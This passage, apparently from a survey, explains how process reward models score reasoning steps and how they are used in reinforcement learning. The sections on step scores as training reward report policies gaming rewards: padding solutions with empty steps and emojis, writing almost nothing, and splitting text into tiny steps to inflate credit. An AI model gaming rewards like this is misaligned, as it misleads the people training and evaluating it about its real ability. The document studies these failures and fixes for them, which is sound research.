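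In practice, this happened on none of the 2024 and 2025 AIME competition problems, 3.0% of GPQA questions, and 14.3% of questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with fewer possible wrong answers. When all four models agreed on a GPQA question, they were right only 77% of the time. Some of their shared mistakes came from following a common convention, such as giving a result in the usual textbook unit when the question needed a different one.

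A panel could replace a grader when the aim is to pick an answer or label answers for training, but it can't replace a step grader. Because it compares only final answers, it would accept the face-mask solution, and it has nothing to compare when a question states the conclusion and asks for a proof.

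## Can steps be scored without judging them?

Annotators and model graders read a step and decide whether it is sound. Several methods replace that decision with a measurement, such as how often a model reaches the right answer when it continues from the step. Nobody has to understand the step, so these methods can score a very large number of steps. But most of them still need a reference answer, and a step can score well without being correct.

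### Finishing the solution many times

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer. To estimate it, they give a model called the completer the problem and the solution up to that step, and have it write N rollouts, each ending in an answer. A program compares these answers with the reference answer and produces one of two labels:

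soft label = (rollouts with the right answer) ÷ N

hard label = 1 if at least one rollout has the right answer, otherwise 0

If 6 of 8 rollouts are right, the soft label is 0.75 and the hard label is 1. The researchers used 8 rollouts per step and labelled about 440,000 solutions this way.

A step's chance of leading to the answer is different from its correctness. The invented trace that begins with 17 × 23 = 381 has a false first line, but suppose one of eight rollouts corrects the product to 391. The line then gets a hard label of 1, just as a correct line would, and a soft label of 0.125. On a very hard problem, a correct step can get 0 for both labels.

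With hard labels, extra rollouts make a wrong step more likely to be labelled correct. If the completer recovers from a mistake in 10% of its rollouts, the chance that the mistake gets a hard label of 1 with N rollouts is 1 − 0.9ᴺ, which is 34% with 4 rollouts, 57% with 8, and almost 100% with 64. Wang, Li and colleagues saw this effect when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. Hard labels from a 70-billion-parameter completer were 86% accurate with 4 rollouts. As the number of rollouts grew, the hard labels became less accurate, while soft labels moved closer to the human ones.

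It is less clear whether soft or hard labels train a better PRM. Wang, Li and colleagues found no substantial difference when their PRMs chose among solutions. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, tested how well PRMs classified single steps. Accuracy was 70.1% with soft labels and 63.3% with hard labels. Both findings can be true, since better step grading often makes little difference to picking answers.

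*Math-Shepherd* also tested reinforcement learning with the PRM giving a reward after each step. The accuracy of Mistral-7B, a small open model, rose from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. With an ORM giving a single reward at the end, the model reached 81.8% and 31.3%. Step rewards therefore helped, but the single final reward was enough to produce most of the improvement.

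### Finding the first error with fewer rollouts

Running eight rollouts from each step of a ten-step solution takes 80 rollouts. At that rate, scoring the 512 solutions in one round of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training would take about 41,000. Researchers therefore tend to use rollouts to label a training set for a PRM, then use the PRM to score solutions.

Luo and colleagues reduced the computation needed with a method called OmegaPRM. A PRM can learn from solutions labelled only up to the first error, so OmegaPRM uses binary search to find that error. It starts rollouts from the middle of a solution with a wrong answer. If any rollout reaches the correct answer, it treats the first half as correct and searches the second. If none does, it searches the first half.

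Suppose the first error in an eight-step solution is in step 7. The search tests the solution after steps 4, 6 and 7. Some rollouts from steps 4 and 6 succeed, but none from step 7 do. With 8 rollouts per test, this takes 24 rollouts, compared with 64 for testing every step. In general, for M steps and k rollouts per test, the search reduces the number of rollouts from about kM to about k log₂ M.

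The search relies on every test being right. If the real error is in step 3 and one rollout from step 4 happens to repair it, the search moves to the second half and never rechecks the first. It then labels the first four steps as correct and places the error in a later step.

OmegaPRM saves its rollouts as branches of a tree so that it can search them for errors too. It prioritizes wrong rollouts that start from a point where most rollouts succeed, because these contain mistakes the model should have been able to avoid. Lightman and colleagues had a similar reason for showing annotators convincing wrong solutions.

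With the same computing budget, OmegaPRM produced 15 million labels, 75 times as many as the 200,000 produced by testing every step. The researchers split solutions into about 16 pieces. At that length, binary search alone would reduce the testing roughly fourfold, so most of the gain presumably came from reusing rollouts.

As its main result, the paper reports that the method raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini Pro on 500 MATH problems from 51% to 69.4%. But the 69.4% comes from a vote among 64 solutions, weighted by the PRM's scores, and an ordinary majority vote among the same solutions scored 67.2%. The PRM therefore added 2.2 percentage points over the majority vote, while a PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K added 0.4.

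### Allowing for the completer's ability

Rollout labels depend on which model, or completer, writes the rollouts. Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, compared the labels from four completers with the human labels in ProcessBench. On problems that a completer rarely solved, its labels tended to place the first error too early, because it failed even from correct steps. More capable completers also placed errors too late on problems they usually solved, because they could repair the first mistake and failed only after several had built up.

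To correct for this, the researchers estimate how often the completer solves the problem from scratch, which they call its self-confidence, and adjust the soft label:

adjusted label = min(soft label ÷ self-confidence, 1)

Suppose 3 of 8 rollouts from a step succeed, giving it a soft label of 0.375. If the completer solves the problem from scratch half the time, the adjusted label is 0.75. A completer that always solves the problem from scratch would need 6 successes out of 8 to give the step the same adjusted label.

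Ding and colleagues use these adjusted labels only near the apparent first error, where the error's location is least certain, and hard labels elsewhere. They also save rollouts by testing only solutions with wrong answers, and only on problems the completer usually solves. Their first dataset used a completer with just 1.5 billion parameters. The method needed 6% of the usual computation and raised a PRM's ProcessBench score from 19.9 to 59.1.

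Part of the saving comes from problems on which the completer is confident. For these, the researchers treat every step of a solution with the right answer as correct, without testing it. They found few errors in such solutions, but those errors go into the training data labeled as correct. The method also produces no labels for problems the completer can't solve, where a PRM might be most useful.

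### Rewarding progress

A soft label describes the whole trace so far, so a harmless line gets a low score if it comes after a serious mistake. Scoring the change in the chance of success avoids this. If Vₖ is the chance of reaching the right answer after step k, the progress made by that step is

progress = Vₖ − Vₖ₋₁.

In the invented example below, the chance of success before the first step is 0.60.

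| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sets up the problem well | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| 2. Makes a mistake | 0.25 | −0.50 |
| 3. Continues correctly from the mistaken result | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| 4. Notices the mistake and fixes it | 0.90 | +0.65 |
| 5. Gives the right answer | 1.00 | +0.10 |

Unlike the labelling rules for annotators, progress scores blame only the second step and give the fourth the most credit.

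The progress scores add up to 0.40, which is the final result minus the starting chance (1 − 0.60). This is always true because the intermediate chances cancel out. Progress rewards therefore change only which steps get the credit, not how good the solution is overall. Which steps get the credit also depends on the training algorithm. Under *DeepSeekMath*'s rule, which adds the scores of later steps to each step's own score, the mistake in step 2 would get −0.50 + 0.00 + 0.65 + 0.10 = +0.25 before normalization.

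Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues argued for this kind of reward in *Rewarding Progress* (2024) and used a separate model to measure it. One reason to use one is that progress measured by the policy itself shows only which steps are better than usual for that policy. The policy's chance of success before a step is the average of its chances after all the steps it might write next, so its progress averages zero. Another model can give different information. For example, a strong policy may succeed from both a clear opening and a confusing one, while a weaker model succeeds only from the clear one. But a weaker model may also fail to finish a valid argument that is too hard for it, which would lower the step's score.

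Small changes take many rollouts to measure. With 8 rollouts before the step and 8 after it, the estimate of a fall from 0.75 to 0.25 has a standard error of about 0.22. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 150 rollouts at each point. Some mistakes, such as the one in the face-mask solution, cause little or no change.

### Step scores from answer labels

A model trained only on whether whole solutions are right can also provide step scores without any extra rollouts. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) introduced this method, called an implicit process reward.

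It uses two copies of a language model. One, π_ref, stays fixed as a reference. The other, π_φ, learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but instead of adding a part that outputs a score, the researchers define the score of a solution y as

r(y) = β log [π_φ(y) ÷ π_ref(y)],

where β is a constant. The score is positive if π_φ finds the solution more likely than π_ref does. Training converts r(y) into a probability between 0 and 1 and adjusts π_φ so that this probability predicts whether the answer is right.

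A language model's probability for a whole text is the product of its probabilities for each token, given the tokens before it. The logarithm turns that product into a sum:

r(y) = Σₜ β log [π_φ(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ÷ π_ref(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)].

Each term is the reward for one token, and a step's score is the sum over its tokens. With β = 0.05, a step of 40 tokens, each 10% more likely under π_φ, scores 40 × 0.05 × log 1.1 ≈ 0.19. The running total works like an estimate of how well the solution is going, so these scores are also a form of progress reward.

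However, the training labels apply only to the total score, so nothing directly tests whether the model has divided it correctly among the steps. The model has to learn how to divide it from patterns across many solutions, such as a type of step that appears mostly in wrong ones. This seems to work reasonably well for ranking solutions, since *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* found that adding step-level training data brought no improvement.

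*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used the method in reinforcement learning and called the result PRIME. In each round, the policy wrote four solutions to each of 256 mathematics and programming questions. A program checked the answers, and the results served as both outcome rewards and new training labels for π_φ. Each token's advantage combined the outcome reward with the implicit rewards of that token and all later ones. π_φ started as a copy of π_ref, so at first every implicit reward was zero.

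| Model | Average accuracy on seven benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 28.8% |
| Outcome reward only, 240 rounds | 36.9% |
| PRIME, 240 rounds | 41.0% |
| PRIME, 592 rounds | 43.9% |

At 240 rounds, PRIME was ahead on every benchmark except AIME 2024, where both methods scored 20.0%. In a longer comparison of 800 rounds, it led by 3.7%, so its advantage lasted beyond the early rounds.

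PRIME also took 40% as many rounds to reach the same training reward. Each round was about 28% longer (680 seconds instead of 531), almost entirely because of updating π_φ, so PRIME needed about half the time overall. Cui and colleagues found it essential to keep updating π_φ, because a version trained in advance and then frozen became less accurate as the policy changed.

These benchmarks measure final answers, so they don't show whether PRIME's solutions contained fewer wrong steps. PRIME's labels also mark solutions like the face-mask one as successes.

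Zheng and colleagues list several other methods that need no step labels, including FreePRM, which labels steps provisionally according to whether the answer is correct. For software agents, *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) trains on pairs of attempts at the same task, so that the better attempt's implicit step rewards have the higher sum. Comparing pairs works for any kind of result that can be ranked. The paper describes PRIME as suitable only for tasks with a success-or-failure reward, which seems too strong, because PRIME's reward for code was the share of tests passed.

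### How predictable the answer has become

If the right answer is known, a model can also estimate a step's value without finishing the solution. Researchers add the reference answer directly after the step and measure the probability the model gives it. This takes one pass over the text, while a rollout generates the rest of the solution token by token.

The simplest reward is the increase in that probability, but a policy could then lower it deliberately and collect a reward for raising it again. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) prevents this with a measure called marginal information gain, which compares each step with the best point so far. If ℓₖ is the score for how predictable the answer is after step k, and hₖ₋₁ is the highest score before that step, then

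gₖ = max(ℓₖ − hₖ₋₁, 0).

Suppose the score starts at 1 and goes to 3, 2 and 4. The three steps earn 2, 0 and 1. The total reward is always the highest score reached minus the starting score, so a detour doesn't change it. Rewarding every increase would instead give 2, 0 and 2, including one point for regaining the point lost in the second step.

The reward also doesn't penalize a trace for abandoning the right answer. A trace that goes from 1 to 4 and then falls to 2 keeps its full reward of 3. This could matter in practice, since Wang, Xu and colleagues found in *MR-ALIGN* that models often abandoned a right answer as they reasoned. A check of the final answer would still penalize such a trace, so the two rewards need to be used together.

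Other work applies similar measurements to agents, whose steps are often actions:

- *IG-Search* (2026) scores a web search by comparing how likely the right answer is with the documents the search found and with random documents. The comparison controls for the effect of simply adding more text.
- *Mosaic* (2026) scores whole stretches of an agent's work, including the points where the agent replaces its history with a summary. If the right answer is less predictable from the summary than from the full history, the summary has probably lost something important.

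All of these methods can reward a step just for hinting at the right answer, because a correct guess makes that answer more predictable even when nothing supports the guess.

In *P2S*, presented at a 2026 conference, Zhong, Liu and colleagues instead compare the trace with a complete line of reasoning. They give the policy the question and the right answer, have it write several reference traces, and keep the one that makes the answer most likely. A step scores well if the trace so far, compared with a masked version of it, makes some remaining part of the reference trace more likely.

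They designed this for questions with free-form answers in reading comprehension and medicine. The step scores are combined into one reward per solution, with more weight on later steps. They are used only when every solution in the group fails, since GRPO would otherwise provide no training signal. The computation grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so the method caps that number. Its likely weakness is that a valid argument can score badly because it differs from the reference trace.

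*GRAIL* (Pala, Toh and Poria, 2026) keeps the ordinary outcome reward and changes only how much of it each token receives. It measures how sensitive the model's final answer is to each earlier token, using the same kind of gradient calculation that training uses to adjust a model. Tokens that affect the answer more get a larger share of the advantage, and filler words get a smaller one. This requires one extra forward pass and one backward pass per solution, and no reference answer beyond the one used to check the result. Across five models, average accuracy was 3.6 percentage points higher than with GRPO.

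But a token can influence the answer by being wrong. If the policy relies on "2 days in a day" to reach 12, and 12 earns a reward, Pala and colleagues' method could reinforce that phrase more strongly than GRPO does.

### Checking steps with formal tools

Formal tools can test a step directly, without relying on the answer it leads to. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) uses them to label steps for training PRMs. For logic problems, it turns each step into an inference and checks it with Z3, a program that can determine whether a set of logical statements can all be true. The step is valid if the premises can't be true while the conclusion is false. Because each step is checked separately, a valid inference from an earlier mistake can still pass.

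The paper also uses Isabelle, a proof assistant (software that checks formal proofs line by line), on school-level word problems. A 7-billion-parameter language model first translates the problems into Isabelle's language. The translation is the weak point, because Isabelle can check only what the translation states. In the face-mask solution, Isabelle would pass the calculation 6 × 2 = 12, but it could catch the false claim about the length of a day only if the translation included that claim.

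*Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (2024) translates problems into Lean, another proof assistant. It trains a grader using the first error Lean's compiler reports, treating everything before the error as correct and everything after it as wrong. This gives exact labels with little effort, but a translation can compile and still mean something different from the original problem.

These tools can check an inference without a reference answer, but someone has to state the problem precisely. That is feasible for logic puzzles and much of mathematics, but much harder for a claim such as "the patient's symptoms suggest an infection", where people would disagree about what follows from the evidence.

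Bhat (2026), in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, avoids free-form reasoning as far as possible. The method builds a program from ten small operations, some of them carried out by small language models, and gives each operation a contract that its output must satisfy. A failed contract shows which operation went wrong. The method uses these failures and the errors in the final output to search for a better program, without changing the base model's weights.

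Some contracts guarantee the property they check. For example, one operation is allowed to add only phrases from a fixed dictionary, and ordinary code can confirm that it invented nothing and left nothing out. But a language model still judges which terms to expand. Other contracts can detect certain faults but can't prove that the output is right. For instance, a flight booking request may have every field in the correct format and still contain the wrong date.

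Bhat, who works at CoreThink AI, reports that the programs beat models trained with reinforcement learning by an average of 27.8 points across a programming benchmark and a customer-service benchmark. These are the developer's own results. The paper excludes tasks such as summarization, where quality is a matter of judgement and there is no specification to check against.

### Requirements, costs and errors

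| What is measured | What supervision it needs | Main cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of rollouts from each step | Reference answer | Often 8 rollouts per step | Passes a mistake the completer can repair, or rejects a correct step it can't finish from |
| Success of rollouts, with binary search | Reference answer | Often 8 rollouts per test, but few tests | One lucky rollout moves the search past the real error |
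| Progress | Reference answer | Many rollouts before and after each step | Misses small changes and mistakes that don't affect the answer |
| Implicit reward | Correctness of each final answer | About 28% more time per round in PRIME | Rewards wrong steps that often accompany right answers |
| Predictability of the answer | Reference answer | One pass over the text per step | Rewards an unsupported guess |
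| Likelihood of a reference trace | Reference answer, from which the policy writes the trace | Several extra traces, and passes that grow with the square of the number of steps | Penalizes a valid alternative approach |
| Influence of each token on the answer | Correctness of each final answer | One extra forward and backward pass per solution | Reinforces a mistake that the right answer depended on |
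| Validity in a formal tool | Formal statement of the problem or step | Translation into formal language | Checks a mistranslation, or misses whatever the translation leaves out |
| Compliance with a contract | Specification for each operation, plus about 100 examples per task | Designing the operations and searching for a program | Passes an output that meets the specification but is wrong |

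## What happens when step scores become the training reward?

Once a PRM's scores become the training reward, the policy gradually learns to write whatever the PRM overrates. Simply adding up the scores can start this problem.

Suppose a PRM gives 0.9 to every step of a correct five-step solution, for a total of 4.5. The policy then pads the solution with seven true but useless lines, such as restatements of the question. If the PRM also gives each of these lines 0.9, the total rises to 10.8, although the solution is no better.

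| How the step scores combine | 5 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.5 | 10.8 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Minimum | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.59 | 0.28 |

The problem comes from adding the step scores. The PRM judged each of these steps correctly, because every line is true. Multiplying the scores, as Lightman and colleagues did for ranking, has the opposite fault, since it penalizes a policy for writing out more correct steps. Averaging is safe from padding only when all the steps score alike. Four steps at 0.9 and one at 0.1 average 0.74, and seven padding lines at 0.9 would raise that to 0.83, while the minimum would stay at 0.1.

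### Points for an emoji

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) saw a policy learn to pad its solutions during training. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, with PPO (proximal policy optimization), which is older than GRPO and uses a second model to predict future rewards. A right answer earned 5 points, and the policy also received the PRM's score, at most 1, after each step. The PRM had learned from rollout labels like those in *Math-Shepherd*.

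| Training reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Answer check | 30.6% |
| Answer check and ORM | 30.6% |
| Answer check and PRM, after 1 pass through the data | 11.2% |
| Answer check and normalized PRM, after 2 passes | 29.7% |
| Answer check and normalized PRM, after 5 passes | 12.4% |
| Answer check and PRM with both fixes | 31.4% |

The trained model was given a problem about finding the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. It wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve" without doing either, and these scored 0.98 and 0.93 from the PRM. Later in the solution, a lone emoji scored 0.20 and the word "nothing" scored 0.13. The solution's total reward was 146.42, about 29 times the reward for a correct answer. Even a low score added to the total, so low scores did not discourage empty steps.

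Normalizing the scores, as *DeepSeekMath* does, delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. Gao and colleagues also tried two older remedies, a fixed penalty per step and a length adjustment, on artificially padded solutions. With either one, a padded solution could still score higher than the original.

Their own fixes, called Clip and Delta, limit the total reward a solution can get from its steps. Clip subtracts a threshold from each step's score and sets any positive result to zero. With a threshold of 0.9, all 12 lines of the padded solution get zero reward, and a step scored 0.4 gets −0.5. Since no step's reward can be above zero, adding lines can't increase the total.

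Delta rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. If the three steps before the final answer score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, their rewards are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.3. Training credits each step with its own reward plus all later ones, and these sums equal the original scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Each step is therefore credited with only its own score, not the scores of later steps. The credit for the final answer depends only on the answer check.

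With both fixes, accuracy was 0.9 percentage points higher than with the answer check alone, so the fixes mostly served to undo the damage the PRM had caused. In further tests on six models, adding the corrected step scores improved results on nearly every measure, but strong models had little room to improve. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the full training raised MATH accuracy from 83.30% to 83.38%.

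Adding an ORM made no difference, probably because it only estimates what the answer check already measures. Uesato and colleagues had found a benefit from training on ORM scores, but they used the ORM instead of the answer check. They also counted trace errors, which Gao and colleagues did not.

### Rewarding the weakest step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, trace the hacking to a mismatch between ranking and training. Researchers often rank solutions by their lowest step score, but standard reinforcement learning maximizes the sum of the step scores. Their method, PURE, uses the lowest score in training too. Every step up to and including the weakest gets the weakest step's score, and later steps get nothing.

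The invented scores below run from −1 to +1, and the credit is what each step receives before the algorithm subtracts a baseline.

| Step | PRM score | Credit with the sum | Credit with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct | +0.8 | +1.8 | −0.6 |
| 2. Correct | +0.9 | +1.0 | −0.6 |
| 3. Wrong | −0.6 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| 4. Continues from the wrong result | +0.7 | +0.7 | 0.0 |

With the sum, even the wrong step gets positive credit because the next step scores well. The minimum removes that credit, but it gives the two correct steps the same low credit as the wrong one, much as an answer check would. In practice, PURE uses a smoothed minimum that gives the lowest scores most of the weight, so steps don't all receive exactly the same credit.

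Cheng and colleagues give an example from their own training in which the first three steps only planned the solution and the other six carried it out with mistakes. Summing the step scores made the planning steps more likely and the mistaken steps less likely, which teaches a policy to plan without ever solving the problem. This happened even though their PRM was trained on human labels, from PRM800K. PRM800K's labelling rules may have contributed, because annotators marked steps that only set out a plan as neutral, and Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as good.

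The experiments used three Qwen models, of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Training on the minimum of the PRM's step scores, with no answer checks, matched the results of answer-only training in 30% as many rounds. Training on the sum of the scores collapsed almost immediately. The best model, trained on the PRM's scores with a 10% share of answer-check rewards, averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks.

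Adding a step can lower the minimum step score but never raise it, so a policy might write very little to avoid a low score. Cheng and colleagues found policies that hacked the PRM by writing one step or none, and they changed how they calculate the baseline partly to prevent this. The answer check was imperfect too. It accepted some long, highly repetitive solutions as correct, and these made training collapse within five updates.

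### Why DeepSeek gave up on step scores

*DeepSeek-R1* appeared in January 2025, between these two papers, and lists PRMs among DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts. The company found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether an intermediate step was correct. Labels from models might not be good enough, while human labelling would not scale. A learned PRM would also lead to reward hacking, and retraining it to keep up would take more computation and complicate training.

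DeepSeek agreed that a PRM can rank finished solutions or guide a search, but thought the benefit too small to justify the extra computation in large-scale training. It used rule-based checks for reasoning tasks instead.

This account describes a developer's experience without a controlled comparison, but Gao and colleagues' results support the concern about hacking. DeepSeek called such hacking inevitable, which now seems too strong, because whether it occurs depends on how training uses the scores. DeepSeek returned to a learned reward for the proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, though it had to keep retraining the grader.

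Rewarding even a mild preference about the form of a trace can reduce performance. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning training placed only one reward on the trace itself, for keeping to the target language, and this slightly reduced performance in DeepSeek's tests. DeepSeek accepted the loss because the traces were easier to read.

### When outcomes carry enough information

DeepSeek's success shows that answer-only training can work, but not how efficiently it uses its data. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* addresses this with a procedure that turns outcome data into step rewards:

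1. Collect solutions that each have only a total score, and split them in half.
2. On one half, find the step-scoring rule whose scores come closest to adding up to the known totals.
3. Use the rule to fill in step scores on the other half, then run any algorithm that needs step rewards.

For example, if solutions with steps A and B score 1 and solutions with steps A and C score 0, the rule can attribute the difference to B and C without step labels.

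*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that, apart from a constant factor, the error of such a rule is at most

H^(3/2) × √(C × log(|R| ÷ δ) ÷ n).

The error is the difference between a policy's true average reward and the average the rule predicts. H is the number of steps, n the number of solutions, |R| the number of candidate rules, and δ the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. If solutions double in length and C stays the same, the guarantee requires eight times as many solutions.

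C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often the new policy takes a particular step in a particular situation and how often the old policy, which produced the data, did. Earlier analyses compared whole solutions, which can give enormous ratios. If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make the right choice at each of 20 steps, it is 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely to make all 20. But C can be as low as 2 if many routes lead to the same situations.

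Whether this helps with written reasoning depends on what counts as the same situation. Cheng and colleagues define it as the problem plus every step written so far. By that definition, different traces never reach the same situation, the last situation contains almost the whole solution, and C is again a million. Outcome data may still be no worse than step labels, but the theorem guarantees very little for either.

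The theorem also assumes that the outcome is the sum of the true step rewards. A step's reward therefore measures its contribution to the result, which isn't the same as its validity. And the data must already cover what a good policy would do, so the theorem doesn't explain how a policy finds its first right answer to a hard problem.

The same paper also shows that, when rewards are measured by rollouts, rewarding each step for its progress leads to an optimal policy, whichever policy generates the rollouts, but rewarding the chance of success after each step may not. For example, if the chance of success stays at 0.9 while the policy repeats itself, each repetition earns another 0.9 under the second reward but zero under the first.

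### How the signal fades over a long trace

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, is more pessimistic. The paper studies long processes in which only the final result is visible, such as factory production lines and reasoning traces. Each later step blurs the difference between a good early step and a bad one. It may, for example, repair a mistake or spoil a sound start. If each step preserves a fraction η of the signal, the result of an H-step process retains η^(H−t) of the signal about step t. At η = 0.85, less than 1/3,000 of the signal about a step remains 50 steps later.

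The data needed to judge a step grows exponentially beyond a certain distance from the result. Emadi calls this distance the critical horizon. In a factory example with 10,000 finished items, the horizon is about 47 stages when η is 0.85 and 72 when η is 0.90. More data extends the horizon only slowly. By the same calculation, ten times as many items would add about 14 stages at η = 0.85.

Sampling more solutions to the same problem, as GRPO does, has limited benefits because the results are correlated. If the correlation between each pair is 0.25, any number of samples is worth at most four independent ones. Emadi therefore recommends checking intermediate steps, though not necessarily every one. If the signal fades at a constant rate, evenly spaced checks are best.

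The two theories can both be right because they assume different coverage. The procedure in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* works well when C stays moderate, while Emadi analyses a setting where C grows exponentially with length.

Emadi's limits may be too strict for actual training, though. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained with answer rewards, improved greatly as it learned to write long traces. The analysis assumes that a fixed policy produced all the data, whereas a policy in training writes new solutions every round. It also counts a solution as successful only if every step is valid, but a policy can make an error and correct it later in the trace. What the policy learns on one problem may also help on another.

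### Letting the answer check decide

A more immediate weakness of outcome reward is that GRPO often learns nothing because every solution in a group is wrong. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that this happened on 45.6% of MATH problems for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and still on 39.9% after one pass through the training data. On DAPO-MATH, a harder set, the share fell only from 82.9% to 78.2%.

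Their method, VeriGate, uses ordinary GRPO whenever a group contains both right and wrong answers, and uses a PRM only when every answer is wrong. Other methods limit the learned score in different ways. *ReCode* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) counts it only when a program passes all its tests. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces VPPO, which uses a PRM only to find the first error in a wrong solution.

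| Method | When the learned score counts | Policy | Answer reward only | With the learned score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCode | The program passes every test | Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 54.9% | 58.5% |
| VeriGate | Every solution in the group is wrong | Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 24.8% | 27.8% |
| VeriGate | Every solution in the group is wrong | Qwen2.5, 7B | 42.0% | 43.6% |
| VPPO | The solution is wrong, up to its first error | Qwen3 base, 4B | 33.7% | 35.4% |
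| VPPO | The solution is wrong, up to its first error | Qwen3 base, 8B | 36.6% | 38.0% |
| VPPO | The solution is wrong, up to its first error | Qwen3 instruction-tuned, 4B | 42.9% | 44.8% |

The percentages are average accuracies on each paper's own benchmarks, so gains can be compared only within a paper. All the policy models are small by current standards.

### When the answer is right

ReCode gives 1 point for the required format, 1 for passing every test, and up to 1 more for the quality of the reasoning if the tests pass. A failed program therefore can't outscore a successful one through better-looking reasoning. The quality score still rewards the process, though it applies to the whole trace, not each step. It also gives GRPO a training signal when every program in a group passes.

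To train the reward model, Fan, Zhang and colleagues had a larger model write a trace, then produce a better version and a worse one by changing its factual accuracy, logic or coherence. The reward model learned to prefer the better of each pair. It judged traces poorly, choosing the better one in 62.6% of 219 pairs that two of the researchers had checked by hand. Guessing would give 50%, and GPT-4-Turbo scored 63.7%. The policy still improved, perhaps because the tests limited the harm from the reward model's mistakes.

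The gains were uneven. Accuracy on the medium problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, rose from 15.1% with answer reward alone to 20.8%, but on the hard problems it stayed at 9.7%. In one example, the policy trained only on test results wrote a program that passed the basic tests but did not handle negative numbers, while the ReCode policy's reasoning covered them at the start.

### When every answer is wrong

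VeriGate's results also allow a comparison with and without the restriction. The table gives the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on the same six benchmarks.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer check only | 24.8% |
| Product of the PRM's step scores only | 10.0% |
| PRM's step scores only, each step credited with later ones | 21.7% |
| Answer check, with the product used when every answer is wrong | 26.7% |
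| Answer check, with credited step scores used when every answer is wrong (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

Restricting the PRM mattered more than how the scores were combined. At 7 billion parameters, training on the product alone did much less damage, averaging 40.9% compared with 42.0% for the answer check.

Agrawal and colleagues also scored solutions to a set of hard problems with two PRMs, one used in training and one not. Solutions from the policy trained on the product alone got 0.51 from the training PRM but only 0.03 from the other. Solutions from the policy trained with VeriGate got 0.20 and 0.14, respectively. Both policies answered fewer than 2% of the problems correctly, so the first policy's high score showed that it had learned to write solutions its training PRM scored highly, not to solve more problems.

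The paper reports improvements of about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one, but these are averages of relative changes, which exaggerate gains on low scores. Accuracy rose by about 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points. More than two-thirds of the 12% comes from AIME 2024, where the larger model answered one more question out of 30, raising its score from 6.67% to 10%. The smaller model's gain also came mostly from one benchmark. Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO without a PRM, averaged 26.6%, only 1.2 points below VeriGate.

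VeriGate doesn't remove the incentive to pad, because it credits each step with the sum of its own score and the scores of all later steps, then compares that sum with the group's average. Agrawal and colleagues prove that raising every step's credit by the same amount has no effect. But padding one solution raises its credit relative to the others. In a group made up of the five- and twelve-step solutions above, with every step scored 0.9, all five steps of the shorter solution would fall below the average. The restriction prevents this in any group where an answer is right.

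### Up to the first error

VPPO starts from the observation that wrong solutions often begin with correct steps. The PRM found at least one correct step before the first error in 88% of 3,000 sampled wrong solutions, and the first error came about a third of the way through on average. GRPO penalizes those correct steps along with the rest.

Liu, Yu and colleagues also had a model continue from the correct beginnings of its failed attempts at AIME 2025 problems. It solved 8 of the 30 problems this way, after failing all 32 of its original attempts at each of those 8. But the continuations gave it up to 1,024 more attempts per problem, so some of the successes may be due to the extra attempts alone.

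In training, each token in a right solution gets a credit of 1. In a wrong solution, each token before the first error gets 0.5 and the rest get 0. Suppose every solution in a group makes its first error exactly halfway through. The average credit per token is 0.25, and subtracting it leaves +0.25 for tokens in the first half of each solution and −0.25 for those in the second. GRPO would give both halves zero.

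A small theoretical model suggests how much this could matter on hard problems, where right answers are rare. The number of samples needed grows roughly like 2ᴴ ÷ H when learning from outcomes alone, but roughly in proportion to H with VPPO's reward, where H is the number of steps. For 20 steps, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, that is about 52,000 against 20. The model covers the search for a first right answer, which *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* leaves out, but it assumes a grader that can find the first error.

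The policy learned to exploit this reward too. The software identified steps by markers such as "Step 1" and "Step 2", and rewarded all the text before the first low-scoring step. The policy began splitting its work into many tiny steps, so that more of the text came before the one marked wrong. DeepSeek had warned that steps are hard to define, and here the policy could raise its reward by changing where they began and ended.

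The researchers addressed this by not rewarding the last tokens of the correct beginning, as many as there were in the problem's prompt. This greatly reduced the number of steps and improved accuracy, but they acknowledge that it is a practical fix with little theory behind it.

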